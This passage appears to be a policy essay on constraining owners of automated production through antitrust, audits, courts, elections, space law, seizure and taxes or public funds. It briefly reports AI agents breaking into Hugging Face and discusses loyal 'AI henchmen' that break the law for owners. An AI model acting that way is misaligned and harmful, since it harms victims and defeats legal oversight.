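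These rules could stop an owner from getting past a chokepoint by buying the company that controls it. In 2020, the chip company Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, a British firm whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also used. The FTC sued to block the purchase in December 2021, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. A government could use the same law against an owner of automated production who tried to buy the main supplier of robot magnets.

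Merger control does not apply to an owner who builds her own magnet plant, because she isn't taking over another company. Monopoly law also fits her badly, because courts usually judge a company's power by its position in a market. In Carvalho's example of a family whose robots make what the family wants, the family sells nothing and so has no market share, however many robots it owns. Monopoly law also covers dominant buyers, so it might apply if the family bought up most of the world's copper, but it applies much less to someone who already owns the copper.

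Antitrust cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, won in August 2024, and received the judge's decision on remedies in September 2025. If an automated economy doubled every year, close to Binder's estimate, it would grow about thirtyfold during a case of that length. Judges can freeze a company's conduct during a case, but they would have to do so before the evidence was complete.

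### Audits and disclosure

Officials can't easily restrain a company if they don't know what it is doing. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that imposes safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third American state to do this, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit.

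Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. An auditor checks whether the developer has met these and other duties. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes.

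The federal government chose a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as one page long. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and have a committee of independent board members review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

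The companies have since agreed to some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the schedule that the White House announced on 3 December. The table shows this schedule alongside the Illinois law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* is the source for the law's penalties.

| | Illinois law | White House accord |
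|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Developers of the largest AI models with yearly revenue above $500 million | The companies that signed |
| Who receives the auditor's findings | The public and state officials, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| When it begins | The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty on 1 January 2028 | Companies hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and aim for a board review by 31 January 2027 |
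| Penalty for breaking it | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | None |

The accord would bring in auditors a year earlier, but a company could ignore it without paying a fine. The company might still face legal trouble if it had misled the public about its promises. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The Illinois fines are small for companies of this size, since even $3 million is 0.6 percent of the revenue at which the audit requirement begins.

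Congress could also override the Illinois audits before they start. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside auditing. On 19 November, one of its sponsors outlined a change that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that she had still not released the full text ten days later.

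Neither the law nor the accord addresses a small group that owns automated production. The Illinois audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An owner who used her AI to run her own mines and factories might have no revenue, in which case she would not need an audit. The law is also aimed mainly at AI that escapes control or helps people make weapons. It covers theft by an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight, but would not cover theft that the system's owner ordered.

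Regulators have paid less attention to robots than to AI models. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) reviewed American, European and British policy and concluded that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving vehicles do not cover all the risks of more capable machines. They also worry that such robots could concentrate power, and they recommend compulsory testing and certification. Governments would then at least know what kinds of robot were in use.

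Disclosure rules also rely on people inside the company. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The newspaper had seen internal emails. A company run by three people and many AI systems would have far fewer employees who might object or speak to a reporter. AI could partly make up for this by helping auditors read every log and invoice, if the owner had to hand over complete records and someone else chose the auditors' software.

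### Courts

Private lawsuits can restrain a company even when regulators do nothing. Plaintiffs in a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in argue that the company is responsible even though its agents acted autonomously. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and such a warning can matter to a company that needs investors' money.

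An owner whose machines financed their own expansion would need less outside finance, and she would have little reason to fear fines if she bought and sold almost nothing. A court can usually collect from a company by freezing its bank account, but in her case it would have to seize land or machines. Judges rely on other people to do that, and a mine they declare illegal will keep running unless somebody goes there and stops it.

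The owner also relies on courts to make other people recognise her title to land or stay out of her factories. A judge could refuse to help her until she obeyed earlier rulings. This would be a serious threat to most owners today, but a much less serious one to an owner who could guard the land herself.

### Elections

Voters can replace the officials who issue permits, bring antitrust cases and write audit laws. In the American elections of November 2026, the Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll result does not show which policies those voters wanted.

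New laws might still take a long time. The president can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, more than the Democrats have. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take over part of their work. Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster, as Texas might under its new governor.

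Elections are a more promising check on fully automated production than strikes, because a vote counts whether or not anyone needs the voter's labour. But an election only changes who gives the orders, and doesn't stop work directly as a strike does. Owners could spend heavily on campaigns, or persuade the winners that restraining owners would make the country fall behind its rivals. The result also has no practical effect if officials and police ignore the new government's instructions.

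### The deep seabed and space

Some resources lie outside any state's territory, where states cannot rely on territorial control. Coastal countries have rights to seabed minerals out to at least 200 nautical miles. Beyond national limits, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats minerals as the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of mining.

The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A 1980 law lets the American government license its own companies to mine the international seabed, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up these licences. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through an American subsidiary. A mining company can therefore look for the government whose rules suit it best. But it still needs ports and ships, and other countries could refuse to buy its metal.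 An owner who used the metal in her own factories would not need buyers, so to stop her, countries would have to act against her ships or ports.

In space, Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes the Moon and other celestial bodies "not subject to national appropriation", so no country can claim a lunar crater or grant a company ownership of one. But since 2015, American law has given US citizens the right to own, use and sell any space resources they extract. The same law disclaims US sovereignty over any celestial body. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the ocean. Critics reply that a government can't grant rights to something it has no right to take itself.

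The fishing comparison becomes less convincing if machines can copy themselves. The NASA study's lunar factory would have turned more and more soil into machines. Its owner might never claim the land, but she would legally own everything she dug out of it, and her machines would occupy the ground, so nobody else could use it without moving them.

States would still have some control, because Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires them to authorise and supervise their companies' activities in space. A company needs permission to launch rockets, so a government could stop a lunar factory by refusing launches for as long as the factory needed deliveries from Earth. Once the factory could make every part itself, a government could still arrest its owners, most of whom would probably live on Earth, or take control of the equipment on Earth that sent the factory its instructions.

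### Who enforces the law when machines do the work

All these limits eventually require someone to act against an owner who refuses to comply. Today that means police officers, soldiers and officials, who can also refuse illegal orders. Such refusals mattered in South Korea in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, attributed this partly to citizens' resistance and partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

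Automated forces would carry out orders fully unless someone had designed them not to. If a private company supplied and updated a government's automated forces, the government might be unable to use them to enforce the law against the company or its owner. The government could reduce this danger by running its own machines, buying from several suppliers and controlling the software itself, but the people in charge of the software would then need checks on their power.

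Automating ordinary government offices can also weaken the government's control. During the Texas permit pause, campaigners noticed that some data-centre construction permits were still going through. The environmental agency said it had suspended them, then shut down its whole electronic filing system so that staff could review paper applications. It could do this because it still had staff who knew how to process the permits, which it might not have after years of full automation.

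Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that designers build AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from their owners. They contrast these with "AI henchmen", loyal agents willing to break the law for their owners. If a court forbade an owner from digging under a village, her law-following excavators would stop even if she told them to continue. The law would then constrain her somewhat even if she needed no workers, suppliers or customers.

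Machines that obey every law would give little protection against a bad ruler who controls the legislature, because he could make almost anything legal. The machines would also need to handle cases where lawyers disagree, perhaps by waiting for a court's decision before doing anything irreversible. An owner who can retrain her machines might remove the requirement to obey the law, so governments would have to inspect machines in use as well as new models, and deny power or parts to any that failed inspection. This would be easier while owners still bought chips and other parts from a few suppliers.

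Human refusal can also do harm. Soldiers have refused to protect minorities, and officials have quietly blocked laws they disliked. Well-designed machines might apply the law more fairly than some police forces do. But one bad update can change how thousands of machines behave if they all run the same software, whereas people can disagree about an order and change their minds separately.

### Seizing an automated firm

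Automation also makes a company easier for a state to take over. When Iran nationalised its British-run oil industry in 1951, British technicians left, Britain organised a boycott of the oil, and the refinery at Abadan almost stopped. A state that seized a chip company today would have a similar problem, because the engineers could resign. If machines did all the work, the state would need only the site and control of the software.

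Even a strong government may need legal authority to seize factories. In April 1952, President Truman seized America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies' own managers kept running the mills on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had exceeded his powers, and he gave the mills back. To keep them, he would have had to defy the court and retain the managers' cooperation, which a president would not need at a fully automated steelworks.

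The owner could make seizure harder by locking everyone else out of the controls, programming the machines to shut down if she lost control, or spreading the machines over several countries. But a government that acted early, while her machines depended on its land and on outside suppliers, would probably have the advantage. An owner who expected this would have a reason to pay taxes and obey regulators, so the possibility of seizure could strengthen other limits.

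The effect of a seizure on the public depends heavily on which government carries it out. An elected government could run the factories for everyone's benefit or sell them to many owners. But a ruler who controlled both automated industry and automated police would need neither workers nor taxpayers, and citizens would have lost the private owner as a possible counterweight. Nationalisation therefore moves the danger from a company to the state, and helps only if courts and voters can control the state better than they could control the company.

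### Collective bargaining over information

People could instead use the leverage they have now to win lasting protections. AI companies still need information that people produce, such as journalism, research and recordings of skilled work. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, propose that these producers form organisations to negotiate over it. They argue that copying information costs almost nothing, so competition drives its price towards zero and most of the gains go to companies large enough to collect and exploit it. At the extreme, they fear a "capital singularity", in which very few actors control most money, information and markets.

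Workers could get more for recordings of their work by bargaining together. Suppose 10,000 plumbers have recorded their repairs, and a robot maker needs the recordings of any 1,000 of them to build a plumbing robot worth $50 million to it. No single plumber is essential, so the company might buy 1,000 sets of recordings for $100 each. If all 10,000 plumbers negotiate as a group and get half of the $50 million, they each receive $2,500.

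Under American law, an agreement like this could count as illegal price-fixing by competitors. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask governments to create antitrust exemptions for such groups. They doubt that regulation alone could solve the problem, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. That influence could also block the exemptions.

The plumbers' bigger problem is that they can sell most of their knowledge only once. After the robot has learned the trade, the company needs new recordings only if plumbing changes. Vincent and colleagues list future payments and limits on how companies use the information as possible contract terms. These would help more than a single payment, but only as long as courts enforced the contract. Companies have also already copied a great deal of what people have written, and they may need less human information in future because, as Goldstein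 and Salib observe, AI companies increasingly train models on problems with checkable answers.

Like the remote operators in Manila, the plumbers would therefore have to bargain while the company still needed them. They might ask for something better than money, such as a lasting share in the company or a say in where it uses the robots.

### Keeping labour necessary

Another proposal is to steer technology so that production continues to need people. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that machines that imitate people reduce workers' bargaining power, while machines that help people do new things can preserve it. A government could fund research into tools for nurses instead of robot nurses, or require a person to supervise certain machines.

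Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to protect democracy in this way. Competition between countries is a good reason to agree with them about the long run. Suppose a country requires one worker for every ten robots and has 10 million workers to spare. It can run at most 100 million robots. If a neighbour without the rule starts with the same number and doubles it every year, it will have 3.2 billion after five years. The first country would be under heavy pressure to drop the rule, unless both had agreed to follow it and could check that neither was cheating.

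A legal requirement to employ people also gives them less leverage than a real need for their work. New Jersey forbids drivers to pump their own petrol, so every filling station there needs attendants. Almost anyone can learn the job, and the legislature could end the requirement by changing one law. The attendants have jobs because voters and politicians support the rule, and the jobs themselves give them little political power.

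Steering technology could still be worthwhile even if the effect is temporary. Delaying the automation of some kinds of work by ten years would give people ten more years of influence through strikes, taxes on wages and ordinary employment, which they could use to write better laws. The delay would do little good if they assumed that the work would always be there.

Requiring human staff only in the police, the army and the courts would cost much less than requiring them throughout production. The American armed forces and police together employ about 2 million people, a little over 1 percent of the workforce. A fully automated economy could easily afford to keep that many people in positions where they could refuse an illegal order. The main difficulty would be military competition, since a government with human soldiers might fear losing a war to a country that had replaced them.

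## Taxes and public ownership

Keeping humans in police and court jobs would not by itself give anyone a share of what the machines make. A government that wanted everyone to benefit could tax the owners, hand out part of the capital, or own some of it on the public's behalf.

### Three ways to share

Suppose robots worth $1 trillion earn $100 billion a year in a country of 10 million people. The government could tax 30 percent of the earnings and pay everyone $3,000 a year. It could instead give citizens 30 percent of the robot companies' shares, so that each person held $30,000 of shares and earned $3,000 a year from them. Or a public fund could hold the same shares and pay out the earnings.

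People get the same income in all three cases until a government wants to stop paying. Those paid from taxes depend most on the government's goodwill, because one budget can end their payments. If a government cut the fund's payments, the fund would still own its shares, so voters could later restore the payments, but recipients would go without the money until then. Citizens who own shares themselves are the safest, because a government would have to take property from 10 million people to end their income. However, they can also sell their shares, and a person who sells all of hers to pay a debt loses the income from them.

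In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel favour spreading ownership of capital, because this spreads power as well as income. They see little other reason to keep private property in a fully automated economy. A state that owned everything could let AI managers run competing firms and divide the output equally, but whoever controlled that state would control all production.

All three methods assume that the government can still make owners comply, which automated forces under private command could prevent.

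### A yearly tax on capital

Trammell and Patel, like Piketty, recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital. They think full automation would make redistribution easier to justify, because a government would no longer need to reward hard work and because people tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

The necessary tax rate depends on how fast capital grows. In the earlier saving example, owners with 10 percent of all capital reinvested 90 percent of their income and everyone else reinvested half. With a 50 percent return, holding the owners' share at 10 percent would require the government to take 12.4 percent of their capital every year and the others to invest what they received. With a 5 percent return, a tax of 1.7 percent would be enough. Norway, one of the few countries with a wealth tax, has a top rate of about 1 percent.

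A heavy tax on capital also discourages saving, and under full automation less saving means permanently slower growth. If an economy with a 50 percent return reinvests 60 percent of its income instead of 80, it grows by 30 percent a year instead of 40. After 20 years it is 190 times its original size instead of 837 times.

Officials would also have to value capital that nobody buys or sells. Carvalho's family, whose robots make everything the family wants, would have almost no income that an ordinary income tax would cover. A capital tax could apply to the robots, but the family might have no money to pay it. The government would then need to accept payment in machines or goods.

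### Taxing what owners consume

A flat tax on consumption does not discourage saving. Suppose the tax takes $20 of every $100 that an owner withdraws to spend. She can buy $80 of goods today, or invest the $100 at 50 percent and buy $120 of goods next year. Waiting gets her 50 percent more, the same as it would without the tax. If the government instead took 40 percent of her investment return, she could buy $100 of goods today or $130 next year, so waiting would get her only 30 percent more.

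In a note added to the essay in January 2026, Trammell and Patel say that such a tax, with the proceeds paid equally to everyone, would cause no inefficiency in an economy where output is proportional to capital. This is a concession about how to fund a basic income, because their original argument emphasised taxes on capital.

The tax does much less to stop wealth from concentrating. An owner with $100 billion who earns $50 billion and spends $5 billion would pay $1 billion, or 2 percent of her income, and her capital would still grow by 45 percent. The January note accepts that capital could still become completely concentrated. According to the note, people who object to concentrated wealth because of the power it brings need taxes that take a larger proportion of larger fortunes over time. A progressive consumption tax might achieve this, but owners could put off spending until a friendlier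 government lowered the rate.

### Inheritance taxes and compulsory spending

Trammell and Patel see inheritance taxes as especially promising. People tend to care less about their heirs' money than about their own future spending, and roughly half of what they leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. A tax on large inheritances should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would. Trammell and Patel would also top up small inheritances, perhaps with a payment for every baby.

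However, inheritance taxes come only once in a generation, and in the saving example the owners' share of all capital rises from 10 percent to 91 percent in 30 years. If the government then took half of their capital and gave it to everyone else, their heirs would still start with about 45 percent of all capital.

Trusts make it harder to tax wealth at death, because a trust can continue after the person who set it up has died. Britain instead charges many trusts up to 6 percent of their assets every ten years. A trust that grew by 45 percent a year would grow to about 41 times its size between charges.

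A government could also require owners to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as the United States requires of charitable foundations. An owner who earned 50 percent and had to spend a quarter of her assets each year could grow her fortune by no more than about 25 percent. If the government confiscated any part of the required amount that she didn't spend, the rule would work like a 100 percent tax on saving above a limit.

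Trammell and Patel warn that owners might count investment in research as spending. The rule also lets the owner choose what to buy, which could be guards, political campaigns or a private army. Taxing the same money would let voters decide how it is spent.

### Why land taxes have a ceiling

A tax on land doesn't reduce the amount of land, and the owner can't move it abroad. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, and they keep drilling, partly because they can deduct their investment costs and partly because they can't move the oil fields to another country.

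A tax on a natural resource can't raise more than the resource earns. If an acre rents for $100 a year and the tax is $60, the landlord keeps $40. If the tax is $110, owning the acre costs him $10 a year, so he gives it up. The same limit applies to all natural resources together. They earn at most about 5 percent of world income, so even taxing away all of that income would provide only about $670 a year for each person on Earth. The other 95 percent of world income could still go to a small group.

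In practice, the government would collect less, because it is hard to separate the value of a field from that of its irrigation system. City land would add to the total, but its value comes mainly from being near other people, as Trammell and Patel point out, and robot factories would not need to be near people.

The ceiling could rise if the number of machines grew while the supply of land and minerals did not. The size of the rise depends on how easily other inputs can replace resources. The table starts from a 5 percent share and keeps the quantity of resources fixed.

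| Growth in machines and labour together | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 times | 34% | 5% | 1.6% |
| 100 times | 84% | 5% | 0.5% |

If resources are hard to replace, a land tax could eventually pay for almost anything. Trammell and Patel expect the share of income going to resources to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, though it may stay low for a long time first. A government could prepare for that change at little cost now by keeping public land, or by leasing it instead of selling it.

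### When capital can leave

A country that taxes machines more than its neighbour does may end up with fewer machines. Even if a plant is hard to move, like a smelter, its owners can wait for it to wear out and build the next one elsewhere.

Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She puts all new investment in the other. According to Trammell and Patel, the lower-tax country has twice as much of her capital after around a decade if the return is 5 percent, and by the end of one year if it is 100 percent. The exact time depends on whether she also moves the profits from the higher-tax country, as this calculation shows:

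| Yearly return | She reinvests profits from both countries in the lower-tax one | She reinvests only the lower-tax country's own profits there |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8.3 years | 14.2 years |
| 50% | 1.0 year | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 0.6 years | 1.0 year |

These times assume that existing machines last. AI hardware might instead lose 30 percent of its value a year. If the investor's machines did so and she replaced the losses only in the lower-tax country, that country would have 1.9 times as much capital as the other after a year, even if she earned no profit.

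Factories that needed no local workers could also operate in more places. Trammell and Patel add that machines might work in international waters or in space, beyond any country's ordinary tax system.

A government could instead tax owners based on where they live, since most people care more about that than about where their machines are. Moving a factory abroad would then not reduce an owner's taxes. But the owner could still move abroad, and the tax office would have to find out what she owned in other countries.

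### Whether governments could act together

If every country taxed capital at the same rate, owners could not save tax by moving it. Governments have sometimes achieved part of this. In 2010, Congress threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from the United States if they hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals' profits. But in January 2026, under American pressure, governments agreed to exempt American-based companies from much of the minimum tax.

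Trammell and Patel fear that coordination will become harder. Tax havens have small economies today because they have few people, so larger countries lose little by punishing them. An automated haven could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it. In an extreme case, if returns were 50 percent a year and every investor in the world put all profits into a haven that started with 1 percent of the world's capital, the haven would have half of it within two years.

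Construction delays would slow this down, and a small haven might run out of land. Investors would also have to trust it with machines that a larger neighbour might seize, so some might prefer to pay taxes to a country that could protect them. Large countries therefore probably have more bargaining power than the simple calculation implies, especially while they still control essential suppliers.

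Trammell and Patel also hope that AI could help governments catch cheats and credibly promise to punish them, though they call this hope tenuous. Coordination would be easiest to start before the tax haven had grown. Even an agreement that began with a very low tax rate could establish who owned what, and where.

### Whether taxing capital hurts workers

Albrecht argues that even a worldwide capital tax could make workers worse off during the decades when production still needed them. Savers couldn't avoid the tax by moving their money abroad, but they could spend it instead of building machines. If they insist on a 5 percent return after tax, and the government takes half of the return, the return before tax has to rise to 10 percent. It rises because people build fewer machines, which also leaves each worker with less equipment and lowers wages.

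A simple calculation of how large the loss could be assumes that capital starts with a third of income, the elasticity of substitution is 1, machines don't wear out, and savers always demand the same return after tax.

| | No tax | 20% tax on capital income | 50% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | $100.00 | $89.40 | $70.70 |
| Wages | $66.70 | $59.60 | $47.10 |
| Tax revenue | none | $6.00 | $11.80 |
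| Wages and revenue together | $66.70 | $65.60 | $58.90 |

Workers lose even if they receive all the revenue. The danger to wages increases as capital's share of income grows. For small changes,

fall in wages ≈ (capital share / labour share) × rise in the pre-tax return

where both changes are percentages. If capital earns a third of income, a 1 percent rise in the pre-tax return lowers wages by about half a percent. At a capital share of 76 percent, it lowers them by about 3 percent. Albrecht therefore thinks that the easy substitution and mobile capital in Trammell and Patel's account of inequality also undermine their remedy. He would expect governments in a partly automated economy to keep using familiar tools, such as wage subsidies.

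His result depends on savers cutting back until their after-tax return is as high as it was before the tax. He treats this as a long-run benchmark and says it could fail. Some very rich people may keep saving for power or status whatever the return. Existing machines also can't vanish when a tax begins, so workers could gain for some years before they lost.

The objection is weaker during a boom. If machines earned 50 percent a year and owners required 33 percent to cover impatience and obsolescence, a tax could take part of the difference without making new machines unprofitable, though it would still leave owners with less to reinvest. Once production no longer needed workers, people without capital would have no wages to lose, and any revenue would help them. Trammell and Patel therefore have the better argument about full automation, but Albrecht's is better for a long transition in which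 people still work.

Both sides could support taxes on land and consumption during that transition. Albrecht mentions the economist Basil Halperin's point that these taxes would remain available even if workers' share of income fell to zero.

### What American voters decided in 2026

In November 2026, California voters rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* reports that supporters expected it to raise $100 billion over five years, mostly for healthcare. The tax would have excluded real estate and some retirement assets.

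California voters rejected the proposed billionaire tax and passed Proposition 42, which bans new taxes on most personal assets. The table also includes the Proposition 42 result, from the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026), and other measures, from WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*.

| Measure | Result |
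|---|---|
| California: one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth | Rejected, 52% against |
| California: ban on new taxes on most personal assets | Passed with just over 51% |
| California: keep higher tax rates on incomes above $371,000 | Passed |
| Washington: 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million | Upheld |
| Colorado: graduated income tax, reaching 8.4% above $1 million | Passed |

Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also approved new taxes on incomes above $1 million. American voters were therefore more willing to tax high incomes than large fortunes, although the campaigns differed too. Opponents of the billionaire tax outspent supporters by ten to one, and one committee raised more than $333 million, including large donations from technology billionaires such as Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed the tax.

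Some billionaires may have moved their money out of California before the vote because of the proposed tax. A Stanford study cited by CBS News found that billionaires who had left the state took about $540 billion with them, or 30 percent of California's billionaire wealth. The study estimated that the tax would likely raise $30 billion. The tax would have raised at most $27 billion from the wealth that left, so most of the $70 billion gap between the two forecasts must have other causes. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz supported the measure and pointed out that California had attracted more venture funding since the measure was introduced.

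California had tried to prevent flight by applying the tax to people who lived there on 1 January 2026, months before the vote. A surprise tax on existing wealth can't change past saving, so it partly avoids Albrecht's objection, but investors who expect another one will save less. Proposition 42 now forbids such retroactive taxes except in a declared emergency.

The new ban covers business interests, digital assets and intellectual property, which are what the owners of automated production would have. It doesn't cover real estate, though a 1978 measure already limits California's property taxes. Only another statewide vote can undo the ban, and supporters of the wealth tax may seek one in 2028. Voters have made it harder for the state to respond if wealth becomes much more concentrated.

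### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

Norway and Alaska have used oil revenue to build large public funds. Norway's government collects oil money through taxes and stakes in oilfields, and puts it in a fund that the central bank manages. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Milliyet's *Norveç Varlık Fonu üçüncü çeyrekte zarar açıkladı* (2026) gives this value as $2.35 trillion and reports that the fund owns an average of 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, with holdings in more than 7,100 companies outside Norway.

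Norway spends money from its sovereign wealth fund through the ordinary budget instead of sending citizens a yearly cheque. Since 2001, governments have followed a guideline that limits average spending to the fund's expected return after inflation, which they now put at 3 percent a year. That allows about 660 billion kroner a year, or roughly $12,500 per person. The fund can also lose money. It gained 9.4 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Positive return on the fund's investments* (2026), but lost 0.5 percent in the next three months.

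Parliament could abandon the guideline at any time. It has lasted because the main parties agree on it and an effective democracy was in place before the oil money came. Investing abroad has also helped, because it keeps politicians from using the fund to favour companies in their own districts.

Alaska relies more on its constitution, which voters amended in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into the Permanent Fund and protect the principal from spending. Legislators can spend the investment earnings. According to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), the fund is worth $91.9 billion, and the $3.8 billion transfer supplied about two-thirds of the revenue legislators can freely spend.

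Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its Permanent Fund since 1982. For decades this made the fund very popular, and in a 1999 vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using its earnings to pay for government. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to close a budget gap. The next year, the state's highest court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the money and that legislators had to approve it each year.

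In 2026, Alaska paid almost 600,000 residents a dividend of $1,000 each, plus $200 for energy relief. The legislature set the amount, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), which relays an announcement from the governor's office. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022, although the fund was smaller then. The 2026 payments cost about $720 million, less than a fifth of what the fund sent to the state.

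Alaska has therefore protected the public's assets better than people's income from them. If citizens lived on such a dividend, the constitution would need to guarantee the payment as well as the fund. Even then, a year of bad investments or a large public emergency would create strong pressure to suspend the payment.

### Sharing the gains from AI

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company would give nothing from profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything beyond that. With world output at $110 trillion, a company with $2.2 trillion in profits would give about $230 billion.

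The best time to ask a company for the promise is while it is small, when the promise would cost it little. But the company would still owe little until its profits were enormous. Samsung Electronics may make about $220 billion in operating profit in 2026, according to a forecast in Finance.ua's *Южная Корея может ввести налог на прибыль от ИИ*, and would give only $1.1 billion under that schedule.

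OpenAI's history shows how such promises can change. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap in a 2025 restructuring that left the nonprofit with about 26 percent of the shares. That stake may be very valuable, but the nonprofit no longer has a claim to all returns above a cap.

South Korea has gone further than most countries in saving money from the AI boom. In May 2026, presidential policy chief Kim Yong-beom argued that the public had helped build the industry over half a century and should share its gains. The Dong-Ilbo's *Presidential office floats nationwide AI dividend* (2026) reports that he cited Norway as a model. He suggested spending the money on pensions, young entrepreneurs, artists and basic income for farming and fishing communities. Samsung and the chipmaker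 SK hynix alone might pay more than 100 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027, compared with the 84.6 trillion won that all companies paid in 2025.

Investors reacted badly, and Finance.ua reports that the country's main share index fell by as much as 5.1 percent before recovering part of the loss. Kim explained that he wanted to use rising tax receipts rather than introduce a new tax. The president's office said the idea was not government policy.

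On 2 December South Korea's National Assembly approved a "Future Fund" as part of the 2027 budget. The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026) says the fund is expected to start with 201.5 trillion won, or about $152 billion. Most of this is what the government calls windfall revenue, meaning tax receipts above their long-term trend because of structural change or large economic swings. The main opposition party wanted to repay government debt instead. The Korea Times' *National Assembly passes record $621.4 bil. budget for 2027* (2026) says the final deal lets the government adjust the fund's spending by up to 20 percent without parliament's approval, down from 30 percent, and allows it to use surpluses to redeem bonds.

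The plan did not include a payment to every citizen. KBS World's *S. Korea to Set Up 100 Trillion Won ‘Future Fund’* lists programmes for young people, strategic industries, poorer regions and education, including rural basic income. The budget ministry also wants to save money in booms and spend it in downturns, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Future Fund 'fiscal paradigm shift' for strategic investment* reports. Here is how the fund compares with the two oil funds, using rough population figures:

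| | Norway | Alaska | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per resident | $420,000 | $125,000 | $2,900 at launch |
| Original source of money | Oil and gas | Oil and other minerals | Taxes, mainly from the chip boom |
| Direct payment to everyone | No | Yes | No |

Norway and Alaska could collect large sums because they controlled the oil. South Korea depends on two companies that could build their next factories abroad, and on a chip boom that could end.

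A government could collect taxes from companies in shares instead of money. In 2021, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, proposed an annual tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies, payable in shares, and a similar tax on private land. Every adult would receive part of the proceeds. After ten years, companies would have handed over about 22 percent of their shares. Officials would not have to value a company that paid this way, because 2.5 percent of its shares is always worth 2.5 percent of the company.

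The American government already owns shares in some companies that supply essential technology. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy a stake in the rare-earth company MP Materials. In August the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in return for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants it had already promised. It took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Any profits from these shares belong to the government, and citizens have no individual claim on them.

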